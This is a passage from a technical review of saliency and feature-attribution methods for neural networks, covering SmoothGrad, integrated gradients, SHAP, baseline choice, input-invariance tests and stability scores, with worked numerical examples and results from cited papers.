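| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.4 |

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a one-layer network, $\beta$-smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise that is close to Gaussian. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but they observed that the two methods produce similar-looking maps there. SmoothGrad runs the network once for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 times, while $\beta$-smoothing runs it once.

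Both methods also blur real differences. A ReLU with an input of −1 has a slope of 0, but a softplus unit with $\beta = 1$ has a slope of 0.27 at the same input. In a deep network this happens in every layer. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that gradient maps looked more like those from LRP and Guided Backpropagation as they reduced $\beta$.

Smoothing worked well as a defence. It restored the original map when applied to the explanation of a manipulated image. An attacker who knows about the smoothing could target the smoothed explanation directly, but 100 such attacks produced maps that matched the target less closely than attacks on unsmoothed explanations did, even though the changes to the images were about as visible or more visible.

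### How stable is SmoothGrad guaranteed to be?

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) states that, for any model whose gradient length never exceeds $G$, the SmoothGrad explanation changes by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ times the distance between two inputs. The proof mistakenly drops a factor of two, so the safe limit is $G/\sigma$. For example, $f(x) = |x|$ has $G = 1$, but SmoothGrad's steepest slope is about $0.8/\sigma$, above the stated limit of $0.5/\sigma$.

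This limit doesn't depend on the number of features. For the function that returns the larger of two inputs, the limit is 10 when $\sigma = 0.1$, and the true maximum is about 5.6. The plain gradient of that function has no such limit.

However, the guarantee applies to an average over infinitely many noisy copies. Suppose we explain a single ReLU with 50 copies and use the same 50 noise values for every input. Each copy's gradient jumps from 0 to 1, so the average moves in steps of 0.02. These small steps keep max-sensitivity low, but the local Lipschitz estimate still has no upper bound. If we instead draw new noise for each explanation, even two explanations of the same input will differ. Halving that difference takes about four times as many copies. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues on small networks, SmoothGrad stabilized after about 200 copies.

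They also prove that SmoothGrad converges to the same explanation as a simplified version of LIME that fits a linear model to equally weighted Gaussian samples around the input. LIME's basic idea is therefore compatible with stability, but the standard version for tabular data can sort each feature's values into bins. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, point out that two very similar inputs can then receive completely different explanations, however smooth the model is.

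### Methods that remove features

Methods such as SHAP and occlusion don't use slopes, so their explanations change slowly as long as the model's output does. Khan and colleagues prove that if the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs, exact SHAP scores change by at most $2\sqrt d\,L$ times that distance, where $d$ is the number of features. For the larger-of-two function, $L$ is 1 and the limit is about 2.8, so the ratio of 1 found for its Shapley values is within the limit.

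The limit is weak when there are many features. For an MNIST digit, it is $56L$. The condition on the output must also hold for inputs with features removed, and a network may behave unpredictably on those.

Khan and colleagues tested the idea by restricting the weights of a four-layer network during training so that its output changed more slowly as the input changed. Similar inputs were then more likely to have explanations within a given distance of each other. Some of this improvement may come from smaller SHAP scores. If a model's output varies less, its scores are usually smaller, so the distances between explanations shrink even if the features keep the same ranking.

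### Does smoothing make an explanation less accurate?

A smoothed explanation is worth having only if it still describes the model. Yeh and colleagues measure this with infidelity, their score for how badly an attribution $\Phi$ predicts the effect of a change $I$ in the input:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi(f,x) - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The result depends on which changes we choose. For the larger-of-two function at the input (1.01, 1.00), the table below compares the plain gradient, (1, 0), with the gradient averaged over a disc of radius 0.1, which is about (0.55, 0.45).

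| Change to the input | Actual fall in output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the first input to zero | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Set the second input to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Lower the first input by 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00275 |
| Lower the second input by 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.00225 |

Smoothing halves the infidelity for the two large changes, from 0.50 to 0.25, but introduces an error for the two small changes, which the plain gradient predicts exactly. Whether smoothing makes this explanation more accurate therefore depends on the size of the changes we want to predict.

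Which method has the lowest infidelity also depends on how the input is changed. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest possible infidelity for tiny changes to one feature at a time. If the changes remove one feature at a time, occlusion scores divided by the feature values do best. For a particular way of removing random groups of features, Shapley values divided by the feature values do best. A low score therefore shows that a method suits the chosen changes, but not that it is best in general.

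### Why stability and accuracy can improve together

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the gradient is misleading because it alternates. Their function depends on only one of its two inputs at a time, and it switches between them whenever the gap between the inputs passes a whole number. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests the second input doesn't matter. But raising the second input to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very large region gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 2.

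They also prove that explanations can't be much more sensitive than the model without being inaccurate somewhere nearby. If setting a feature to zero has almost the same effect at two neighbouring inputs, but their explanations predict very different effects, at least one prediction must be wrong. For example, setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 0.01 at (1.01, 1.00) and by 0 at (1.00, 1.01). The gradient predicts falls of 1.01 and 0, so the first prediction is badly wrong.

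Two further theorems concern smoothing itself. If $k$ gives the weight of each neighbour $z$ in the average, and $\Phi_k$ is the smoothed explanation, then its max-sensitivity at $x$ satisfies

$$\text{SENS}(\Phi_k, x) \le \int \text{SENS}(\Phi, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

The smoothed explanation is therefore no more sensitive than the neighbours' original explanations are on average, but it can still be more sensitive than the original explanation at $x$. For example, a ReLU's gradient doesn't change within a radius of 0.1 around an input of −0.2, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.2$ changes by about 0.15 over the same range because some of the noisy copies of the input cross zero.

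The other theorem limits infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\Phi, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

$C_1$ is small when the model's response to changes differs little between $x$ and its neighbours, relative to the error of the neighbours' explanations in predicting the response at $x$. $C_2$ falls as those errors cancel out, from 1 if they are all the same to 0 if they cancel completely. For $C_1 = 0.04$, the fraction is $C_2/0.6$, so the theorem guarantees an improvement on the neighbours' average infidelity if $C_2$ is below 0.6.

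The paper states the theorem for $C_1$ up to about 0.71, but the theorem is informative only when $C_1$ is below 0.25. Above that, the fraction is negative, and a squared error can't be less than a negative number. We therefore need experiments to see how often smoothing helps.

### What smoothing did in practice

Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to several methods, averaging each explanation over 200 noisy copies of the input in which each pixel's value could change by up to 0.2. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average over 50 images before and after smoothing. Attributions are multiplied by the input in all rows except those for MNIST. Infidelity can be compared only between rows for the same dataset.

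| Dataset and method | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

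Smoothing made the explanations much more stable and more accurate on MNIST. On ImageNet, it made them more stable but hardly changed their accuracy. The paper reports that both measures improved for every method and dataset, but the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1.15. That is high, since two unrelated attributions scaled to length 1 are typically about 1.41 apart.

Smoothing also improved accuracy much less than choosing a method suited to the test did. On CIFAR-10, where the test removed square patches from the image, smoothing the gradient reduced infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94, while an explanation designed to minimise infidelity for those patches scored 2.27.

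Too much smoothing makes explanations less faithful to the model. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Someone who chose the radius by stability alone would therefore always choose the largest.

### When smoothing hides what the model does

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that ReLU networks often rely on fine detail, sometimes even on individual pixels, and that grainy gradient maps reflect this. SmoothGrad removes the fine detail by explaining a smoother substitute for the network.

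Sarpong and Commey note that SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a model whose output at $x$ is the original model's average output over noisy copies of $x$. It therefore correctly explains that averaged model, but only if we keep the signs of the gradients. Many implementations average absolute values instead, and the result isn't the gradient of any smoothed model. For example, the slopes of $|x|$ on either side of zero are −1 and 1, which average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1.

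Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how much fine detail a map loses when it is smoothed, and they call this loss the explanation gap. It differs from infidelity, because a smoothed map can lose a lot of detail and still predict the effect of removing a large patch better than the original map does. But smoothing could hide a network's dependence on single pixels, so someone checking for that needs the detail.

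The amount of noise can reverse the ranking of features. For $f = x_1 + 0.3\sin(10x_2)$ at the input (0, 0), the plain gradient is (1, 3), so the second feature looks three times as important as the first.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.41 |

Averaging cancels the rapid rises and falls in the second feature's effect. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that a related method, which averages squared gradients, can give contradictory explanations in the same way when the noise level changes. A smoothed map therefore means little unless we know the noise level, and it helps to check whether the main features stay the same at several levels.

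*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, reviews evidence that noisy copies can also be unlike anything the model was trained on. It adds that in attention layers, noise in the input can move the highlighted regions instead of just brightening or dimming them. Averaging works badly when the regions move. If one map highlights only pixel 3 and another highlights only pixel 5, their average highlights both at half strength, which neither original map does.

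### Retraining the model instead

Another approach is to train a model whose ordinary gradients are stable. The most common technique is adversarial training, which alters each training example within a small radius to make the model's error as large as possible, then trains the model on the altered examples. In Yeh and colleagues' comparison of two MNIST networks, the gradient's max-sensitivity was 2.32 for the ordinary network and 0.21 for the adversarially trained one. Its infidelity was also lower for the adversarially trained network, at 0.36 compared with 2.42.

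These differences are much larger than those from smoothing, but scale may account for part of them. The sensitivity scores appear to come from unscaled attributions, so smaller gradients alone could have lowered the scores. Infidelity is also measured in squared units of the output, so a model whose output changes less tends to score lower.

Yeh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect stable gradients. They show that the adversarial error is at most the ordinary error plus terms that grow with the size of the gradient and the Hessian. But this doesn't prove that reducing the adversarial error reduces those terms, because a quantity can be small while its upper bound is large.

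*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports more mixed results on three image datasets. Adversarial training made the maps steadier under random noise and concentrated the scores on fewer pixels. But it worsened relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, this score rose from 11.03 to 13.12 for the gradient, and lower is better. The score can rise even when the map is steadier, because adversarial training also makes the logits change less.

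Bhusal and colleagues then added a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps during both training and use. This lowered the score to 11.77, still worse than the ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10 the blurring barely changed the score, from 2.55 to 2.54, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary network.

Mehrpanah and colleagues instead trained networks with smoothed ReLUs and found that smoother units gave less grainy gradient maps. Since the smoothed network also makes the predictions, its plain gradient describes the model that people use.

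Retraining can make a model less accurate, whereas smoothing the explanation leaves the model unchanged. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Retraining also replaces the model we wanted to explain. This may be acceptable for a hospital choosing which model to deploy, but a developer investigating why an existing model made a mistake still has to explain that model.

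## Should an explanation change when only the encoding of the input changes?

The tests so far changed the content of an input, if only slightly. But the same content can be encoded as different numbers. One program may store a black pixel as 0 and a white one as 1, while another stores them as −1 and 0. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) argue that the attribution shouldn't depend on this choice, as long as the model is adjusted to compute the same thing from the new numbers. They call this requirement input invariance.

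### Shifting the input and correcting the bias

Their test adds a constant vector $m$ to every input, so that $x_2 = x_1 + m$. Before its nonlinearity, a unit in the network's first layer computes $z = w\cdot x_1 + b_1$, where $b_1$ is the unit's bias, a learned constant. Given the shifted input, the same unit would compute

$$w\cdot(x_1 + m) + b_1 = z + w\cdot m .$$

Subtracting the excess from the bias restores $z$:

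$$b_2 = b_1 - w\cdot m .$$

With this correction in every first-layer unit, all activations and outputs stay the same, and the later layers need no change. The gradient also stays the same, because the weights haven't changed and the same ReLUs are active.

A model with weights (2, 1) and no bias gives an output of 5 for the input (1, 3). Subtracting 1 from both inputs gives (0, 2). Here $w\cdot m = -3$, so the new bias is 3 and the output is still $0 + 2 + 3 = 5$. The gradient is also still (2, 1), but gradient times input changes from (2, 3) to (0, 2). The first feature loses all its credit because the new encoding records it as zero. The attributions now sum to 2 instead of 5 because gradient times input leaves out the bias.

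The axiom of implementation invariance says that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions. It doesn't apply here because the two models compute different functions. Given the original numbers (1, 3), the second would output 8. When the function does stay the same, so does its gradient with respect to the input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that rewriting a model's weights in other coordinates leaves its input gradients unchanged.

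### Digits, boxes and a cat

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then adjusted its biases to make a second network for digits with pixel values from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3 per cent accurate, as the derivation guarantees.

The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input and LRP did not. PatternNet traces a prediction back through patterns learned from the data. Pattern attribution also gave identical maps, because it computes its patterns from how the data vary, and adding a constant doesn't affect that.

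Integrated gradients passed or failed depending on the baseline. It failed with a baseline of all zeros, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. It passed with a black image, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as a uniform image filled with the smallest pixel value in the data. That value shifted from 0 to −1, and the digits' pixel values shifted by the same amount, so the difference between input and baseline stayed the same.

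This black baseline also fails when the shift varies across the image. Kindermans and colleagues added a picture of a checkered box to every digit and corrected the biases as before. The baseline remained uniform because the smallest pixel value is a single number. Every digit now contained the box but the baseline did not, so the box appeared in the saliency map. The same thing happens in the two-feature model if we add 1 to the first input only. The input becomes (2, 3), the bias becomes −2 and the output stays at 5. If the smallest value in the data is still 0, integrated gradients now gives (4, 3) instead of (2, 3). Pattern attribution was the only attribution method that passed this experiment on MNIST.

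Kindermans and colleagues also worked backwards from a map they wanted. If $g$ is the gradient and $\hat s$ the desired map, gradient times input will produce $\hat s$ after the shift

$$m_i = \frac{\hat s_i}{g_i} - x_i .$$

To get the map (10, 0) from our model, we add (4, −3) to the input and set the bias to −5, and the output is again 5. For MNIST, they used a hand-drawn cat as the shift and limited it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with both baselines. They point out that a person would notice a cat, but might not notice a similar manipulation in audio or text. This attack is demanding, though, because the attacker has to control both the encoding of the data and the model's biases, while the attacks on photographs described earlier didn't change the model.

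SmoothGrad did not change any of these results, because the noise it adds is the same in both encodings. For our model, SmoothGrad applied to gradient times input still gives, on average, (2, 3) before the shift and (0, 2) after it.

### A poor method or a poor baseline?

The model can't be the cause of these failures, because it computes the same outputs throughout. The cause may be a change of baseline rather than a flaw in the explanation method. A baseline is itself an input, so anyone who re-encodes the data should re-encode the baseline too. In our example, the baseline (0, 0) then becomes (−1, −1), and integrated gradients gives (2, 3) in both encodings. Leaving the baseline at (0, 0) is equivalent to choosing (1, 1) in the original encoding, which would have given (0, 2) there too.

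The mathematics behind this objection is older than the test. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved that a class of methods, including the one behind integrated gradients, has affine scale invariance. This means that attributions stay the same if we multiply a feature by a positive number $c$ and add $d$, do the same to its baseline, and adjust the model to match. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give the example of temperature, which should get the same attribution whether the model takes it in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

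If the output rises by 0.5 per degree Celsius, then an input of 20°C with a baseline of 10°C gets a score of 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5. In Fahrenheit, the input is 68, the baseline is 50 and the weight is 0.5/1.8, so the score is still 5. With a baseline of zero in both units, the score would be 10 in Celsius and 18.9 in Fahrenheit, because 0°F is much colder than 0°C.

Changing units also shows that the gradient did well in the MNIST test partly because of the choice of test. In the last column below, we multiply the first input by 4, as if switching to a smaller unit, and divide its weight by 4.

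| Method | Original | Both inputs minus 1 | First input times 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 3) | (0, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline fixed at zero | (2, 3) | (0, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline re-encoded | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

The gradient's ranking of the features changes when the units change, so the gradient isn't invariant to re-encoding in general. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that the methods that passed would fail if the two networks had different weights. They also accept that normalising the data to cancel the shift would have let many of the failed methods pass, but they object that this works only for transformations someone has anticipated.

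The objection seems right about integrated gradients, where the user chooses the baseline and can change it. It is less convincing for gradient times input and the version of LRP in the test, which have a built-in reference point of zero. A user who applies these methods as defined can't change that point, so the fault lies with the method.

The test is also still useful for checking how people apply integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient-based implementations use a baseline of all zeros, and what zero represents depends on the preprocessing. It is black if pixels run from 0 to 1 and mid-grey if they run from −1 to 1. Quantus still offers the test but supports only constant shifts, with a default of −1. Its documentation describes shifting the inputs and the bias but doesn't mention the baseline, so a user who fixes the baseline at zero should expect integrated gradients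 to fail the test.

### Can any attribution account for the bias?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, offer a different reply to Kindermans and colleagues. A linear model with $d$ inputs has $d$ weights and a bias, but a saliency map has only $d$ numbers. They prove that no saliency map can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence for every piecewise-linear model. Completeness, which they define loosely, means that the output can be recovered from the map and the input. Weak dependence means that the map stays constant wherever the model follows the same linear formula. In their view, Kindermans and colleagues faulted methods designed for completeness by a standard that suits gradients.

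Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The more important feature switches, although the same formula applies at both points. They find this counterintuitive. However, we should expect the switch, because integrated gradients explains the function's whole rise from the baseline, and the second input matters more at the start of the path.

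Their theorem doesn't mean that a method must fail the shift test. They describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence, but integrated gradients with a re-encoded baseline passes the shift test without satisfying weak dependence. They propose reporting the gradient together with a separate score for each bias. In our two-feature example, the gradient is (2, 1) in both encodings, and the bias score is 0 before the shift and 3 after it. This explanation accounts for the whole output in both encodings, but it isn't invariant because the bias score changes.

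### Re-encodings that mix features

Affine scale invariance covers changes to one feature at a time. When a new encoding combines features, moving the baseline isn't enough to keep the explanation the same. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) discusses this problem for records of overdue payments. Suppose a borrower has made two payments 30 to 59 days late and one payment at least 60 days late, and a model adds up the late payments. With a baseline of zero, the two features get scores of 2 and 1. A second lender counts all payments at least 30 days late (3) and those at least 60 days late (1). The same model now uses only the first number, so the scores are 3 and 0. The very late payment seems to matter in one database and not in the other, even though the baseline in both is "no late payments".

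*Why Groups Matter* proposes treating such features as a group and requiring only that the group's total stay the same. Here the total is 3 in both cases. This seems reasonable, because the individual scores measure different things in the two databases. In the second, changing the count of very late payments while holding the other column fixed only reclassifies a payment that is late either way.

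A similar problem can occur at the output. In some models, a decoder keeps only the direction of the output vector. Multiplying that vector by a positive factor that varies with the input doesn't change the final prediction, but *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) shows that it can change the input gradient of a score computed from the raw vector. Even the gradient then depends on an arbitrary encoding, unless the score we explain depends only on the vector's direction.

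### Choosing a baseline

Re-encoding the baseline keeps an explanation consistent, but someone still has to choose the baseline. We can't easily avoid this choice by switching methods. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) cites a theorem that path methods, which all start from a baseline, are the only methods that always satisfy completeness, affine scale invariance, linearity and a zero score for unused features.

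Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that a black baseline therefore misses the black parts of a killer whale. They also imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal, and note that a baseline of zero would give blood sugar no score for the model's prediction of high risk. Rescaling the data doesn't fix this problem. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) found that methods that multiply by the input overlook dark areas, and that after rescaling they overlook a different colour instead.

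Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, and a random baseline can match the input at some pixels by chance. Averaging the attributions over many baselines reduces the risk of missing pixels that match the baseline. Expected gradients averages over images drawn from the training data, but it needs more samples to converge than a method with a single baseline.

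These baselines would also perform differently in Kindermans and colleagues' test. Kindermans and colleagues tried only the first two in this table, but the other results follow from the same subtraction if we recompute each baseline after the shift.

| Baseline | Same constant added to every pixel | Pattern added to every image |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | fails | fails |
| Uniform image at the smallest pixel value | passes | fails |
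| Noise from a fixed distribution | fails | fails |
| Blurred copy of the input (ignoring edge effects) | passes | fails |
| Average training image, pixel by pixel | passes | passes |
| Sample of training images | passes | passes |

Baselines taken from the training data pass because they shift with the data when its encoding changes. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) instead averages over clipped Gaussian noise, which requires no data but ties the baseline to one encoding. A baseline that passes may still not be sensible. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the average state of a physical system may never occur.

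The best baseline is hard to pick by experiment. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three path methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score based on inserting and deleting the highest-ranked pixels. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Zero baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
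| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline nearly doubled the score of integrated gradients, and each of the three methods did best with a different baseline. The scores also depend on what replaces a deleted pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, even for a linear model, this choice changes which methods are optimal. In our example, replacing the first feature with 0 lowers the output by 2, and replacing the second with 0 lowers it by 3. When the replacement is −2, the output drops by 6 and 5 instead. A deletion test therefore tends to favor the baseline that resembles its replacement value.

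Several researchers instead start from the question that the explanation should answer. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an applicant who was refused a loan and wants to know what to change. Setting the baseline for age to the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero and leaves the credit to things the applicant can control. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, proposes a default question, which is why the model made this prediction instead of a neutral one, such as the average outcome. The method averages integrated gradients over real inputs for which the model's prediction is close to neutral:

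$$A(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}(X_0, x)\;\big|\; f(X_0) = f_0\big],$$

where $f_0$ is the neutral prediction and $X_0$ is a baseline drawn from the data. These baselines move with the data, so the method should pass the shift test.

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) takes the opposite view and chooses a baseline without considering the output. Its main example is object detection, where a model also outputs the coordinates of a box and a black image doesn't produce a neutral box. Hentschel's approach may work for coordinates, since an average box position exists, but it is less clear that anyone would want to know why a box isn't in the average place. Hentschel accepts that other questions call for other baselines. For instance, a doctor may want to know how a scan differs from a healthy one, but the average patient in a hospital's data may be ill.

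## When an explanation changes, is the method or the model at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues moved the highlighted area of a saliency map from a truck to a cloud. They consider each map correct for its own input, so they don't conclude that the explanation methods are broken. They say the difference between the maps is "fundamentally due to the network itself being fragile".

They suggest two defences that leave the explanation method unchanged. One rounds the inputs to a few discrete levels, and the other trains the network so that its output curves less.

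The case for blaming the model is strongest for the plain gradient, which is meant to describe only one point. When a method gives different answers on repeated runs, as Conti and colleagues found with sampled explanations, the method alone is responsible, because neither the input nor the model has changed.

When similar inputs receive different explanations, it is hard to tell whether the method or the model is responsible. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that the usual stability measures assume a smooth model and can be problematic when the model isn't smooth. Several groups have therefore designed scores that allow for changes in the model's behavior.

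### Comparing only inputs with the same prediction

The simplest way to allow for changes in the model's prediction is to discard any pair of inputs that the model labels differently. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) requires a stable explanation only if the model's confidence also stays similar. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) use only the label and leave the effect of a confidence threshold as an open question.

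The study used about 70,000 images and changed each in five ways: a rotation of 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, extra brightness, random noise and heavy compression. Most pairs of original and changed images failed the filter because the network gave them different labels. On average, the label stayed the same in 34.5 per cent of cases after noise was added and in only 0.1 per cent after the shift. One reason is that the networks weren't retrained for two of the three datasets. For example, CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to seven times their width and classified with a network built for ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

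The survival rates are also inconsistent. The average for ImageNet is 63.3 per cent, but even the highest rates listed for the five changes average only 41 per cent.

Among the surviving pairs, Grad-CAM was the most stable method for every network and dataset. On ImageNet it scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 means identical maps, compared with 0.46 for integrated gradients and 0.33 for LIME. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends mainly on the method. Grad-CAM led integrated gradients by about 0.2 on average, while the largest gap between two networks explained by the same method was 0.09.

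The less stable methods aren't necessarily at fault. If all four networks respond very differently to neighbouring inputs, a method that shows those differences will look less stable on all four than a method that blurs them. Grad-CAM blurs them because its map starts as a coarse grid of about 7 by 7 cells.

The rotation test also favours coarse maps. It compares the two maps pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back. If a dog in the picture rotates by 15 degrees, a map that correctly follows the dog loses points, and a finely detailed map loses more than a blurry one.

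### Dividing by how much the model changed

A model can also give two inputs the same label while processing them differently. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small network that separates two classes of points. Some slightly altered points kept their label, but the network's internal values for them resembled those for the other class. Agarwal and colleagues think an explanation should change in such cases.

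They therefore compare the change in the explanation with a change in the model. For an explanation method $E$, their scores have the form

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(D(x,x'),\,\epsilon\big)},$$

where $x'$ runs over sampled neighbours with the same label, the division by $E(x)$ is feature by feature, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The three scores differ only in $D$. Despite their names, they measure instability, so lower is better.

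Suppose two features' scores change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6). Each has changed by a fifth, so the numerator is 0.28. The last two columns show the three scores for some possible changes in the input and the model.

| Score | What $D$ measures | Example of $D$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Proportional change in the input | 0.01 | 28 |
| Relative representation stability | Proportional change in the values of an internal layer | 0.40 | 0.7 |
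| Relative output stability | Absolute change in the logits | 0.10 | 2.8 |

The explanation changed far more than the input but less than the model's internal values, which suggests that the model may have caused the change.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six methods, along with a control that assigned random scores: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP. On each of three tabular datasets (German Credit, COMPAS and Adult), they trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They explained 100 test points per dataset and 50 altered copies of each point. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average by the representation and output scores, 12.7 per cent more stable than the others.

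These scores have a serious weakness when an attribution is close to zero, because the numerator divides each attribution's change by its original value. If a feature's attribution rises from 0.001 to 0.011, the relative change is 10. If the most important feature's attribution falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the relative change is only 0.5. The formula sets a minimum for the denominator but not for the attributions that the numerator divides by, so a feature that hardly matters can determine the result.

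Gradient times input gives a score of exactly zero to any feature whose value is zero, which is common when a dataset encodes categories as zeros and ones. The formula then divides by zero, so any program that calculates it needs an extra rule, which could distort the ranking of methods.

SmoothGrad may benefit from the same weakness. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it with a Captum tool that returns absolute slopes by default. Positive and negative slopes then can't cancel out, so a feature's average is close to zero only if nearly all its slopes are close to zero. Part of SmoothGrad's lead could therefore come from having fewer tiny scores to divide by.

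### Why the three scores can't be compared directly

Agarwal and colleagues report that the median input score was lower than the other two for every method. The three scores divide by different quantities, and the output score's divisor isn't a proportion, so this result doesn't mean that the explanations followed the input more closely than they followed the model. For example, doubling all of a model's logits halves the output score but doesn't change the model's labels or the proportional change in its gradient.

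The representation score also depends on the model's architecture. We could add an internal unit that varies greatly between inputs but later layers ignore. The model's output and gradient would stay the same, but the score would improve because its denominator would grow.

Agarwal and colleagues state a theorem that the input score is at most a constant times the representation score, and they found no violations in their experiments. But their proof mistakenly inverts a ratio in the constant and treats feature-by-feature division as if it were division by a vector's overall length.

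A model with one input and two internal values is enough for a counterexample to the theorem. If the input rises from 1 to 1.01 and the internal values go from (0.001, 1) to (0.011, 1), the input changes by 1 per cent and the first internal value by 1,000 per cent. The input score is then 1,000 times the representation score, but the theorem's constant is about 1, with or without the inverted ratio.

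Even a perfect denominator $D$ could affect the ranking of explanation methods only by changing which pairs of inputs count most. All methods have the same denominator for a given pair, so if one method's attribution changes twice as much as another's, it gets twice the score whichever $D$ we choose. A good choice would emphasise pairs for which the explanation changed but the model did not, which are the pairs most likely to reveal a faulty method.

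Two similar inputs can have the same output score even when their correct explanations differ. For example, a function that returns the larger of two numbers can give the same output for both inputs while the correct gradient switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

### Requiring a similar logit

In *Rethinking Robustness*, from December 2025, Kiourti and colleagues argue that we should judge similarity partly by the model's own output. They count an input $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ if both of these hold:

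$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the class $y$ that the model predicts for $x$. Their score, output similarity-based robustness, is the average Euclidean distance between the attribution of $x$ and those of similar inputs. Lower is better.

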